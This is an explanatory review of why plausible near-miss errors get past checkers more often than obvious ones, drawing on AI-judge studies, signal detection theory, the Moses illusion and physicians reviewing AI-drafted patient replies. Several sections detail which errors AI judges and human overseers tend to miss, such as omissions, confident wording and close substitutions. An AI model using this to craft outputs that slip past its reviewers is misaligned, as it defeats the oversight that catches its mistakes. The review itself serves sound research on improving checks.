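# Why near-miss errors propagate further than obvious falsehoods through AI pipelines

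## What is a near-miss error, and how is it caught or missed?

A near-miss error is a false claim that is close to the truth or fits its context well. A gross error is a false claim that is far from the truth or plainly out of place. If a bridge opened in 1937, a report that says it opened in 1936 contains a near-miss error, and one that says 1637 contains a gross error. Most people would expect an editor to catch 1637 but miss 1936.

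That hunch matters more now that language models work from each other's output. An AI pipeline is a chain of steps in which one model's output becomes the input of another model, a checker or a person. In the bridge example, one model might summarise the county archive, another might write a visitors' guide from the summary, and an AI judge might check the guide before a council officer signs it off. An AI judge is a language model that grades, accepts or rejects an output; researchers also call it an LLM judge, a verifier or an overseer. Organisations already use such pipelines for code review, content moderation and compliance work because models produce work much faster than people can check it, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). If the hunch is right, these pipelines catch silly mistakes but let credible ones through.

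To test whether errors are caught, researchers need claims they know are wrong, and the easy way to get them is to plant them. An injected error is one planted on purpose, unlike a natural error, which a model or a person makes unprompted. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), for example, inserted bugs into code and found that model critics caught many more of them than human contractors did.

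Planting errors lets researchers know exactly which answers are wrong, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B judged answers to 1,929 trivia questions. Some of the wrong answers were Gemma's own mistakes, and GPT-4o had written others deliberately. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible planted answers and 59% of its own wrong ones. In the main experiment, with about 7,200 questions, it accepted 68% of its own. This is unsurprising because Gemma had ranked those wrong answers above the alternatives when it gave them, so it was likely to accept them as a judge. A judge that does well on planted errors may therefore do much worse on natural ones, at least when the same model writes and judges the answers.

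### Distance, plausibility, fit, difficulty and harm

People say "subtle error" and mean any of five things, which need not go together.

Distance is how far the claim lies from the truth. Philosophers have worked on this since the 1960s under the name of truthlikeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) uses the number of planets as an example: there are eight, so "nine" is false but much closer to the truth than "nine billion". Distance also depends on the scale used. If the correct year is 1937, 1936 is off by one year and 1637 by three hundred, but each has only one wrong digit, and a typist could produce either with a single slip.

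Plausibility is how well a claim fits what a given reader or model already believes. It is different from the claim's distance from the truth, much as Karl Popper distinguished closeness to the truth from probability on the evidence. A local historian who remembers that the bridge opened in 1937, the coronation year, will reject 1936 at once, while a visitor who has read about an older stone bridge on the same site may find 1637 reasonable.

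In these examples from *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), a false value's distance from the reference answer only partly explains whether a model accepts it. The researchers gave models documents in which they had altered the answer to a question, then recorded whether the model repeated the altered value. One question asked when a US congressman became chairman of a House committee. The reference answer was 1976, and GPT-4o said 1975 without a document. It answered 1965 when a document gave that year, but stayed with 1975 when the document said 1899. It also didn't adopt 1987, which is as far from 1976 as 1965 is. Another question asked for the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating, and GPT-4o adopted a time ten times longer than the reference. The reference was 49.45 seconds, which is impossible because it would mean skating at over 700 km/h. The altered time of about eight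 minutes was much closer to what a skater can do.

Fit with context depends on the surrounding text rather than the reader's beliefs, and an error can fit its context well even when it is far from the true value. For example, 1967 is thirty years out for the bridge but fits in a chapter on the road-building of the 1960s, while 1936 is only one year out but clearly wrong in a report that dates the last girder to January 1937. Such errors are near-misses on one measure and gross errors on the other, so a study has to state which measure it varied.

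Difficulty of detection means how often a checker finds the error, or how much effort finding it takes. It depends on both the error and the checker. A checker with the archive page open can refute 1936 about as easily as 1637. A generally stronger checker can also miss errors that a weaker one finds. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which models had to spot falsified definitions of technical terms. In 78 cases, both reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) accepted a falsified definition that at least one non-reasoning model rejected. When a definition lacked a necessary part, the reasoning model sometimes filled it in from its own knowledge and accepted the definition as complete.

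Harm is the damage done if the claim isn't caught, and it may not correlate with any of the other four. If a repair grant covers only bridges that opened between 1900 and 1936, a bridge would get money it isn't due if a report wrongly gave its opening year as 1936, but not if the report gave 1637.

### Why "near-miss" can't mean "hard to detect"

The definition of a near-miss error should keep its distance from the truth separate from how difficult it is to catch. If near-miss errors are defined as the kind that checkers usually miss, then "near-miss errors get past checkers more often" is true by definition, like "heavy sleepers are harder to wake", and no experiment could count for or against it.

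*SIN-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can tell if passages from a scientific paper support an answer. It includes an easy set of 24 items with clearly irrelevant evidence and a hard set of 24 "near-miss" items, chosen because their evidence had failed to win agreement during cross-checking. Models did nearly perfectly on the easy set but badly on the near-misses, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 25% and GPT-5 scored 21%. However, items that split one group of checkers will probably trouble the next group too, so these scores are very little evidence that closeness to the truth made the near-misses hard.

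Kumaran and colleagues also partly define errors by how easy they are to detect. Their plausible wrong answers were defined by distance, since they had to be semantically close to the right one. But their easier ones had to be answers that anyone with basic knowledge should reject, or that were obviously incorrect at a glance. The finding is still informative, because GPT-4o wrote the answers before Gemma saw them, and the same mistakes might not have been obvious to Gemma. It supports the claim that one model's judgment of what is an obvious mistake predicts another's.

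The solution is to set the size of the error before anyone checks it. Wu and colleagues mostly did this, multiplying doses and race times by fixed factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century in either direction. For names, they had to use a graded prompt, which changed Bob Green to Rob Greene at the mild end and Blob Lawnface at the comical end. That scale is less precise, but it still doesn't depend on who was fooled.

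### Measuring a single check

A check can fail in two ways. The miss rate is the share of wrong claims that it accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct claims that it rejects. Neither rate is enough to evaluate a check on its own, because a check that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, explains both rates with two quantities, sensitivity and response bias. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an account that is easy to apply to claims. Suppose the checker gives each claim a score for how right it looks. Correct claims score higher on average than wrong ones, but the two groups' scores overlap. The checker accepts every claim that scores above a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations,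 so it measures how well the checker tells right from wrong. Response bias, written c, is the checker's general readiness to accept or reject claims, measured as the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the averages. A negative c means the threshold is below the midpoint, so the checker accepts more claims.

Put the midpoint at zero. Correct claims then average d′/2, wrong claims average −d′/2, and the threshold stands at c. If both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, the shares above the threshold are

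P(accept a correct claim) = Φ(d′/2 − c)

P(accept a wrong claim) = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. The second line is the miss rate, and one minus the first is the false alarm rate. Researchers also run the formulas backwards, from observed rates to d′ and c; *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) does so to study whether language models act when they should.

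Now let an AI judge check a guide full of dates, some correct, some one year off like 1936 and some centuries off like 1637. All the numbers here are invented. For the one-year errors let d′ = 1 and c = −1. The judge accepts Φ(0.5 + 1) = Φ(1.5), or 93%, of the correct dates, and Φ(−0.5 + 1) = Φ(0.5), or 69%, of the wrong ones. For the errors of centuries let d′ = 3 and c = 0. The judge again accepts Φ(1.5), or 93%, of the correct dates, but only Φ(−1.5), or 7%, of the wrong ones. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation changes all three rates:

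| Date in the guide | Accepted at the original threshold | Accepted at the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1937 (correct) | 93% | 69% |
| 1936 (near-miss error) | 69% | 31% |
| 1637 (gross error) | 7% | 0.6% |

The stricter judge lets through less than half as many near-misses, but it also rejects 31% of the correct dates, up from 7%. Its d′ is unchanged, so it is no better at telling near-misses from correct dates.

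In the example, the judge applied the original threshold to every date, yet c was −1 for one kind of error and 0 for the other. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between correct and wrong claims, which moves when the wrong claims move. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar difference in real data, with c at −0.78 for plausible planted answers and −0.14 for unrelated ones, while Gemma accepted at least 97% of correct answers throughout. Such a shift can occur without any change in how strict the model is.

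A single accuracy score mixes the ability to tell two kinds of item apart with the tendency to favor one answer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two hypothetical people in a memory test, one 84% correct and the other 74%. Both have the same sensitivity (a d′ of 2), but the second says yes more readily. The same confusion can make an AI judge look better than it is. Chen and colleagues had five models audit restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and attached increasingly detailed accounts of how each recommendation was produced. The models caught at least 99% of the planted errors at every level of detail. But as the detail increased, one model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, a change that a tester who counted only caught errors would miss.

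People behave this way too. *Re-examining the bad news game* cites a reanalysis of experiments on a game meant to train players to resist fake news. In all but two cases, the game made players more suspicious of headlines in general but no better at telling true ones from false.

The original papers define "false alarm" differently. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* applies the same d′ and c to people reading headlines, but uses "false alarm" for a false claim that someone believes, which is a miss in the terms above. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* and Kumaran and colleagues use it the same way. Chen and colleagues use it, as above, for a correct answer that is rejected, but they reverse the sign of c. The glossary in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses the clearer terms "false-accept rate"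 and "false-reject rate".

The formulas are approximate. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d′ is independent of bias only if both sets of scores are normally distributed and equally spread, and that simple yes/no data can't show whether they are. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, used graded confidence scores to check three small language models and found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. In some, the scores for wrong answers varied only about half as much as those for correct ones. Two judges' d′ values could therefore differ partly because the judges set different thresholds.

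A fairly simple way to compare miss rates for near-miss and gross errors is to mix both with correct claims in one batch, so that the checker can't tell which kind is coming. Both kinds of error then face the same threshold and share one false alarm rate. Separate batches are riskier, because a checker that has just seen a run of dates like 1637 may become more likely to flag any claim.

### Three claims in one

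The idea that near-miss errors propagate further than obvious falsehoods contains three claims, and each could be true without the others:

1. Near-miss errors pass a single check more often than gross errors do, at the same false alarm rate.
2. A later model that finds a near-miss error in its input repeats it more readily than it would a gross error.
3. A larger share of near-miss errors survives the whole pipeline.

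An error that passes a check may still not be repeated. The model that writes the visitors' guide has no instruction to judge the archive summary. It may copy 1936, omit the date, or substitute 1937 from its own knowledge without flagging the change. The experiments in *ClashEval* measure how often models adopt errors like this one, which can't be inferred from how often a checker misses them.

Survival means the share of the errors entering a pipeline that are still present in its final output. It doesn't measure how many errors of each kind went in. If models make far more one-year errors than three-century errors, finished guides will contain far more near-misses even when both kinds survive at the same rate. Counting errors in published text therefore can't show whether near-misses survive more often or models just make more of them. Survival also depends on how the steps combine. A last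 step that compared every date with the archive could remove both 1936 and 1637, even if earlier steps had easily missed 1936, but a 1637 introduced after the last check would be published.

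## Do people overlook small distortions more than large ones?

Psychologists' best-known test of how readers miss errors is a trick question that Erickson and Mattson asked in 1981: "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people said "two", although they knew that the ark in the Bible was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

People missed the error in the ark question even though Erickson and Mattson had warned them that some questions would have something wrong with them, and had given an example. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, modelled their instructions on the original ones. Their example was "Why was President Gerald Ford forced to resign his office?" (he wasn't), and they told people to write "can't say" for any question like it. In the 1981 study, according to an article in The Conversation, 80%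 of people missed the error about Moses and then correctly named Noah when the researchers asked who took the animals. But the ark question seems to fool people unusually often. Across all four of the original trick questions, people gave the wrong answer 52.3% of the time, according to Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*.

Moses is a near-miss error because he resembles Noah and fits a question about the Bible. Erickson and Mattson also tried other names in Noah's place, including Adam, Abraham and Nixon. People overlooked a name more often the closer it was in meaning to Noah, and the illusion disappeared with Nixon. According to *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996), Van Oostendorp and de Mul later found that ratings of how similar two words are predict how often people miss the swap. The ratings measure closeness separately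 from detection, so this result isn't true by definition.

Nixon on the Ark is easy to spot. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) made a finer comparison, using a close and a distant distortion of each of 20 trivia questions. One question had either Moses or Goliath taking the animals on the Ark, and another had either Snow White or Pocahontas leaving a glass slipper at the ball. On average, a separate group of 25 people rated the close versions 39 out of 100 for similarity to the original question and the distant ones 23. Another 200 people answered the questions, each seeing either close or distant distortions mixed with an equal number of undistorted questions.

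With unlimited time, people caught 30.1% of the close distortions and 47.2% of the distant ones. With five seconds per question and a pattern of crosses to memorise, they caught 13.5% of the close distortions and 28.9% of the distant ones. The two groups did about equally well on the undistorted questions, so the people who saw distant distortions weren't simply more inclined to reject everything. This is good evidence that near-miss errors pass a single human check more often than obvious ones. But even with unlimited time, people missed more than half of the distant distortions, so apparently an error has to be as absurd as the Nixon example before nearly everyone notices it.

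### Why people miss the error

People who answer a question about how many animals Moses took on the ark seem to miss the error, rather than noticing it and charitably answering the question the speaker meant. Reder and Kusbit tested this in 1991 by telling some people to ignore small distortions and answer the gist, and others to answer literally and say "can't say" when a question was distorted. People were faster and made fewer errors when they answered the gist. If they normally noticed the error and then overlooked it, the literal task should have been easier, because it leaves out the second step.

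Speckmann and Unkelbach weren't fully convinced by this test, because people may find it easier to answer the gist of a question simply out of habit. They gave 98 students multiple-choice questions that always included a "can't say" option, so students could be both polite and right. The students still chose the answer that ignored the distortion 49% of the time. In later experiments, Speckmann and Unkelbach let people win or lose money on their answers, which reduced the illusion only slightly. This also counts against the idea that people overlook distortions just because they don't make the effort.

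People seem to take in the word "Moses" even when they miss the error. Reder and Kusbit showed people questions one word at a time and recorded how long they spent on each word. If anything, people spent longer on the wrong word when they missed the error than when they caught it.

Reder and Kusbit had people study the relevant facts before the test, for example that Noah took two animals of each kind on the Ark. Studying made people faster and better at answering ordinary questions, but they caught no more of the distortions, so poor recall doesn't explain the misses either. Psychologists call this knowledge neglect: people have the knowledge they need but fail to use it.

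Reder and Kusbit arrived at partial matching by elimination. On this account, people compare a question with what they remember and accept it once enough of it overlaps. Noah and Moses are both bearded old men from the Bible with a story about water. Kamas and colleagues describe the process as a flow of activation through memory. Each word in the question activates related memories, and a person accepts the question if the memory of the ark story receives enough activation. The total activation is limited, and each word has a share of it. "Moses" passes some of its share to the story because Moses has so much in common with Noah, but "Nixon" has no link to the story, so the story receives less.

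Overlooking small distortions could be better than requiring an exact match, even if it sounds careless. People often misspeak, and they rarely ask about a fact in the exact words in which someone else learned it. Kamas and colleagues mention the Russian psychologist Luria's patient S., who was famous for his exact memory but struggled to recognise faces because their expressions kept changing.

### Better detection or more suspicion?

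If people match questions loosely, drawing their attention to the wrong word should help them notice it. Earlier researchers thought it did, because people rejected sentences about Moses more often when the wording emphasized him, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind". But one of the main studies had no matching sentences about Noah, so it couldn't show whether people had become better at detecting the error or just more willing to reject sentences.

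Kamas and colleagues included undistorted questions in every experiment and measured both. They measured sensitivity with A′, which, unlike d′, doesn't assume normal distributions. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect checker scores 1. Each row below compares a control condition with a condition meant to help.

| What was meant to help | Distorted questions caught | Undistorted questions called distorted | Sensitivity (A′) |
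|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the fact beforehand with NOAH in capitals, instead of TWO | 63% → 75% | 3% → 4% | 0.865 → 0.896 |
| Only looking for distortions, without answering | 40% → 62% | 5% → 11% | 0.792 → 0.827 |
| Capitals on MOSES or NOAH in the question itself | 48% → 62% | 4% → 9% | 0.791 → 0.831 |
| A question just before about something unique to Moses or Noah | 47% → 59% | 4% → 3% | 0.792 → 0.836 |

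In the first two experiments, the change in sensitivity wasn't statistically significant, and Kamas and colleagues attributed the improvement to response bias. Capitals in the question raised sensitivity, but they also made people readier to call any question distorted. Only the last method, in which people answered a question such as which sea Moses parted, raised sensitivity without a significant shift in bias. Kamas and colleagues concluded that people match features rather than whole words. Drawing attention to "Moses" brings to mind everything about him, including what he shares with Noah, while the question about the sea brings to mind something that distinguishes him from Noah.

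The paper's subtitle, "Response bias not sensitivity", is stronger than these numbers justify. Sensitivity rose by 0.03 to 0.04 in every row. A small gain was harder to detect in the second experiment, which compared two groups of people, than in the third, where everyone saw both kinds of question. The shift in bias was about as large in the fourth experiment as in the third, although it was significant only in the third. The data therefore don't show that some methods improve detection and others only make people suspicious.

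The paper shows that the share of errors caught can be misleading. In the second experiment, that share rose by 22 percentage points, but false alarms doubled, and the share of distorted questions that people treated as normal barely changed, from 37% to 38%. Much of the apparent gain arose because people in the control condition could say "don't know", while the others had to press "distorted" or "normal". No method came close to ending the illusion, and even with MOSES in capitals, people missed about a quarter of the distortions.

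Kamas and colleagues' findings don't show that response bias explains the gap between small and large distortions. They compared ways of presenting the same close distortions, but didn't compare close distortions, such as replacing Noah with Moses, with distant ones, such as replacing him with Nixon.

Song and Schwarz found a similar trade-off when they made questions harder to read. They gave 32 students the Moses question and an undistorted one, which asked what country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. Some students read both questions in black Arial and others read them in a grey script font. In Arial, 15 of 17 students said that Moses took two animals of each kind, but in the script font only 8 of 15 did. Correct answers to the undistorted question, Switzerland, fell by the same amount, from 15 of 17 to 8 of 15. Those who got it wrong said they didn't know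 or named another country, and no student called the question distorted.

Song and Schwarz attribute this to fluency, the ease with which people process what they read. Text that is easy to read feels familiar, so people trust the first answer that comes to mind. Text that is hard to read makes them doubt that answer, whether it is right or wrong. If so, readers should be more likely to miss an error when it is printed clearly.

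The samples were small, and in the first experiment one student's answer could change a percentage by about six points. A second experiment asked 60 students what swallowed Joshua (the man swallowed was Jonah). The harder font again reduced the number who fell for the question, from 14 of 30 to 7 of 30. Correct answers to the Switzerland question also fell, from 19 to 15, but this time the drop was not statistically significant.

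### Do people sense the errors they miss?

Many psychologists have attributed the illusion to a failure to stop and think. On this view, the answer "two" comes intuitively, and only deliberate effort can correct it. To test this, Beucler and colleagues had 100 people answer each question twice, first within five seconds while memorising a pattern, then with no time limit. People caught 20.4% of the distortions on the first attempt and 35.9% on the second. Nearly half of the correct final answers had also been correct on the first attempt. That share fell to 28% in another experiment with a four-second limit and a harder pattern. More thinking time helped, but for most distorted questions people gave a wrong answer both times.

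People who answered a distorted question wrongly did seem to have some doubt. On the first attempt, they rated their confidence at 72.1% on average, compared with 90.3% for correct answers to undistorted questions. Beucler and colleagues take this as a sign that people partly register an error they don't report.

The difference may also arise because people who know the Bible well are more likely to notice that Moses is wrong, so those who miss the error may be less sure of the subject to begin with. But this can't fully explain the difference. When right and wrong answers are pooled, the reported averages give roughly 77% confidence for distorted questions and 85% for undistorted ones. The researchers randomly assigned the versions, so knowledge of the subject shouldn't differ between the two, and the distortion itself probably lowered people's confidence.

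The doubt may be too slight to be a useful warning. People were only 39.7% confident when they got an undistorted question wrong, but 72.1% confident when they missed a distortion. Their confidence also didn't depend reliably on the size of the error. In the experiment with Moses and Goliath, people who answered wrongly were 74.3% confident after close distortions and 73.4% after distant ones. Asking checkers how sure they are might help decide what to recheck, but these results suggest it wouldn't pick out the near-misses.

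### Remembering and repeating the error

People sometimes miss an error and later repeat it. In an unpublished experiment that Kamas and colleagues describe, people first answered trick questions and then direct ones, such as who took the animals on the Ark. They gave the wrong name 13.8% of the time if they had seen it in the earlier question, compared with 2.7% if they had seen the right name and 3.3% if they had seen neither. Repetition was more common for the half of the questions that fooled people most. On those, people gave the wrong name 21.5% of the time after the distorted version and about 5% after the others.

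False statements in stories have a similar effect. The article in The Conversation describes experiments in which people read a story about a summer job at a planetarium, where the narrator says that Saturn is the largest planet. Readers were then more likely to answer "Saturn" in a trivia test and less likely to answer "Jupiter". In one study, the researchers had tested people's knowledge two weeks earlier. People picked up false claims just as often when they had known the right answer as when they hadn't. But they didn't believe a story in which Pluto was the largest planet.

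Marsh and Yang (2017) write that people tolerate errors less as the errors become more blatant and further from the truth. They cite a 2014 study by Hinze and colleagues, "Pilgrims sailing the Titanic". According to Houts (2021), in *Facts from Fiction*, readers in that study were more likely to repeat plausible false statements than implausible ones. Houts's example of a plausible one is that Lee Oswald assassinated Abraham Lincoln, and of an implausible one that Andrew Johnson did. Oswald is the closer match only because he also assassinated a president. Johnson would be closer if the measure were historical period, since he was Lincoln's vice-president.

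Houts ran a similar experiment for a master's thesis, with 18 short stories and usable data from 128 students. Each story contained a key statement that was true (the largest ocean is the Pacific), a "small lie" (the Atlantic) or a "big lie" (the Red Sea). In a later quiz, students were significantly more likely to repeat a small lie than a big one, but about as likely to answer correctly after either. The size of the lie therefore affected which mistakes students made, without clearly changing how many questions they got right.

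Students gave more correct answers after reading the truth than after reading a big lie. No version left the fact out, so the lies may have done harm, the truth may have helped, or both. Houts also expected students to be more careful if the narrator had already told two big lies, such as that the Pilgrims sailed on the Titanic. But students who had read two big lies repeated the later false statement about as often as those who had read two truths. This suggests that an obvious error early in a text doesn't put readers on guard against a subtler one. However, the sample was smaller than Houts had calculated was needed to detect such an effect, so it may have gone undetected.

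Someone who reads a correction of a near-miss error may later recall the error as fact. *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity* describes earlier work by Vorms and colleagues, who told people whether statements were true or false and then tested their memory of the labels. For plausible statements, people correctly recognised "true" labels more often than "false" ones. For implausible statements, the pattern was weaker and reversed. The paper asks whether plausibility really affects memory, since people who have forgotten a label may simply guess that a plausible statement was true, which could also lead them to treat a corrected error as fact.

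Repetition makes people more likely to believe a claim, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Song and Schwarz attribute it to familiarity, and cite experiments in which people also believed claims more when they were easier to read, even without repetition. People were more likely to accept "Orsono is a city in Chile" when the colours made it easy to read, and more likely to accept "woes unite foes" than "woes unite enemies".

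It is less clear that repetition favours near-misses. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand reported in 2018 that seeing a fake headline once made people rate it as more accurate later, but that repetition had no such effect on extreme claims, such as "the Earth is a perfect square". In 2019 Fazio, Rand and Pennycook argued that repetition raises belief at every level of plausibility. They measured the largest effect for ambiguous statements, but argued that this was because a slight increase in belief hardly shows up in the answers when almost everyone firmly rejects a claim. If they are right, repetition helps absurd claims too, and the main advantage of near-miss errors is that people are more likely to believe them in the first place.

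### From trivia to professional checking

One difference between a professional checker and a student answering trivia is that the checker usually knows the subject. Such knowledge helps people notice errors, but they still miss some. The article in The Conversation reports that even biology graduate students try to answer "Water contains two atoms of helium and how many atoms of oxygen?", though less often than history graduate students do. The history students do better on history questions.

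The reader's task also matters. Rapp, Hinze, Kohlhepp and Ryskin (2014) found that people who had to correct inaccuracies as they read made substantially fewer mistakes afterwards. Just drawing attention to a false statement can backfire. According to The Conversation, readers became more likely to repeat the errors when researchers printed the key information in red and told them to pay particular attention to it. Slowing down an audio version had the same effect. Readers who judged each sentence in turn did better, but they still caught only about 30% of the errors, even though they knew enough to catch at least 70%.

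These tests all involve checking from memory, whereas a professional can look things up. Someone who opens Genesis to check who built the ark doesn't have to rely on a loose match between Moses and Noah. But having the right answer on the page helps only if the reader compares it with the claim. In *The Moses Illusion in reading comprehension* (Cook, 2000), people read passages that introduced something correctly and later referred back to it with a wrong word. Judging by their reading times, they missed the wrong word more often when it was closely related to the right one, even though the right one was in the same passage.

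Laboratory tests also contain far more errors than most documents. Typically, half the questions in these experiments were distorted, and people knew to expect some errors. A council officer who has signed off fifty accurate visitors' guides may read the next one much less suspiciously, and would then miss more errors of every size. So the percentages from trivia tests shouldn't be applied directly to professional work or to people reviewing AI-generated text. The finding that closer errors are harder to catch is more likely to carry over, at least for checks that rely on memory.

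Even that finding is mostly about words. Partial matching depends on shared features, such as a beard or a place in the Bible, and it isn't obvious what makes one year resemble another. Only one of Beucler and colleagues' 20 questions altered a date, moving New Year's Eve from 31 December to 31 January or 31 March.

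## Do people reviewing AI output catch plausible mistakes?

Some doctors now answer patients' questions on online portals by editing and sending replies drafted by a language model. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch errors in such drafts. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

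PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 dealt with all four. According to epocrates, each error got past 13 to 15 of the physicians, and 35% to 45% of them sent the faulty drafts unedited. Some physicians must therefore have edited a faulty draft without correcting the error.

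The physicians missed the ketoacidosis at least as often as the misspelling, although the ketoacidosis could have killed the child. They were apparently no more likely to notice an error that could do more harm. But none of the four drafts contained an absurd error, such as answering a patient's question about a rash with a reply about a sprained ankle. The experiment therefore shows that plausible errors often get past doctors, but it doesn't show whether they do so more often than absurd ones.

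Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Outside experiments, doctors may not read every passage either. In a survey reported in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians said they checked about 70% of AI-drafted content on average, and those with more trust in the tools checked less. They may have skipped only the passages they considered safe. But any error in an unread passage gets through, whatever its size, so partial checking narrows the difference between how often near-misses and gross errors are missed. If a careful reader misses 70% of near-misses and 10% of gross errors, near-misses get through seven times as often. If that reader skips 30% of the text at random, the miss rates rise to 79% and 37%, and near-misses get through only about twice as often.

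Reading everything also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, based on an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations, that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own.

### Why missing steps are hard to notice

The error in the ketoacidosis draft was an omission. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared omissions with other kinds of error. In the study, 800 people each read one AI explanation. Each explanation reasoned step by step about a picture and a short description of a social situation, and concluded that the behaviour was morally acceptable or unacceptable.

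The researchers checked a set of explanations for errors, then altered some of them. They removed a step that the conclusion depended on (an omission), rewrote a step so that it conflicted with an earlier one (a contradiction), or added a plausible detail that wasn't in the picture or the description (a fabrication). Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The researchers also gave altered explanations to an AI judge, using three different prompts.

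| Checker | Sound explanations flagged | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Fabrications caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.5% | 39% | 69% | 66% |
| AI judge, asked only whether there is an error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| AI judge, given definitions of the three errors | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| AI judge, also told to look for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

For people, these rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7 for omissions and 1.4 to 1.5 for the other two errors. Omissions were also hardest for all six models that Park and colleagues tested, which caught 30% to 68% of them, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. The paper is inconsistent about which prompt produced those figures. Asking again didn't help much. When the researchers gave a model the same explanations five times, it never noticed 58% of the omissions.

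A contradiction or a fabrication is visible on the page, but to find an omission, a reader has to work out what the argument needs and notice that it's missing. Readers who know the missing step may also supply it themselves, much as the reasoning models described earlier completed faulty definitions from their own knowledge. This resembles partial matching, in that people accept an argument when enough of it is right.

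Some omissions may not be errors. Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have considered some of the missing steps too obvious to mention. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted hospital discharge notes that found six omissions. When six physicians wrote notes on the same cases by hand, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item. The audit also found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that the patient never had. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. That result is much better than in Biro and colleagues' experiment, but it is based on a single error.

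The last three rows of the table compare two ways to catch more omissions. Giving the judge definitions raised its catch rate from 31% to 79% without adding false alarms, so its sensitivity to omissions rose from about 0.3 to 1.6. Also telling it to look for a missing premise raised the catch rate to 90%, but the judge then flagged half of the sound explanations. Its sensitivity to omissions fell to about 1.3, and it caught fewer contradictions and fabrications than with the definitions alone. The extra instruction mainly lowered its threshold for flagging an explanation. The definitions alone work better, but someone has to know in advance which kinds of error to define.

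People also seemed to judge the reasoning by its conclusion. When the conclusion matched the dataset's label, they flagged 4% of sound explanations and 55% of contradictions. When it didn't match, they flagged 27% of sound explanations and 82% of contradictions. They caught more contradictions, but their sensitivity fell from about 1.9 to 1.5, so an unexpected conclusion appears to have made them more willing to object, not better at finding the fault. Some of the 27% may not be false alarms, because reasoning that reaches a wrong conclusion is arguably flawed. An error is therefore more likely to get through if the conclusion is still what the reader expects.

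The wording of an explanation may have a similar effect. Participants flagged 50% of hedged explanations and 41% of confidently worded ones. Park and colleagues say that confident wording suppressed error detection. However, the percentages appear to include sound explanations, so part of the difference could come from fewer false alarms.

These comparisons group errors by type, not by size. Removing a step can leave a small gap in an argument or invalidate the whole argument, and Park and colleagues didn't separate these cases.

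### Small and large errors in the same test

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the error. They had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general questions: one true, one with a minor fabrication and one with a major fabrication. The answer to one question was "white" in the true version, "pale violet" in the minor fabrication and "neon green" in the major one, which added that space agencies kept this a closely guarded secret. Each of 419 people rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind in random order.

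Participants recognised 28.6% of the minor errors as inaccurate and 52.9% of the major ones. Everyone saw both kinds of error mixed with true answers, so general suspicion can't explain the gap. This is fairly direct evidence that people reviewing AI text miss near-miss errors more often than gross ones. But they weren't good at finding either kind. Two of the five points on the rating scale counted as "inaccurate", so random ratings would have caught 40% of each.

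As in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the definitions partly determined the result, because minor fabrications were supposed to be "not instantly identifiable" and major ones "noticeable". A bigger problem is that the major versions could differ from the minor ones in more than how false they were. The neon green answer also had an extra false claim and a sensational tone, either of which could have revealed that it was false.

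Some people saw a warning on every answer that the information might be inaccurate. They caught 31.8% of the minor errors and 57.4% of the major ones, compared with 25.3% and 48.4% for people who saw no warning. The warning hardly changed ratings of true answers, so it seems to have improved people's judgment instead of just making them suspicious. But it didn't narrow the gap between minor and major errors.

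In a follow-up with 560 people and answers from three other models, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (*Catch Me if You Search*, 2025) again found that people rated true answers as most accurate, then answers with minor errors, then those with major errors. Web search results lowered people's ratings of both kinds of error.

In the 2024 experiment, people could also like, dislike or share each answer. They liked 71% of the true answers, 52% of those with minor errors and 34% of those with major errors. But they shared 12.3% of the answers with minor errors and 11.4% of those with major errors. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that people spread near-misses further.

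### Training models on human approval

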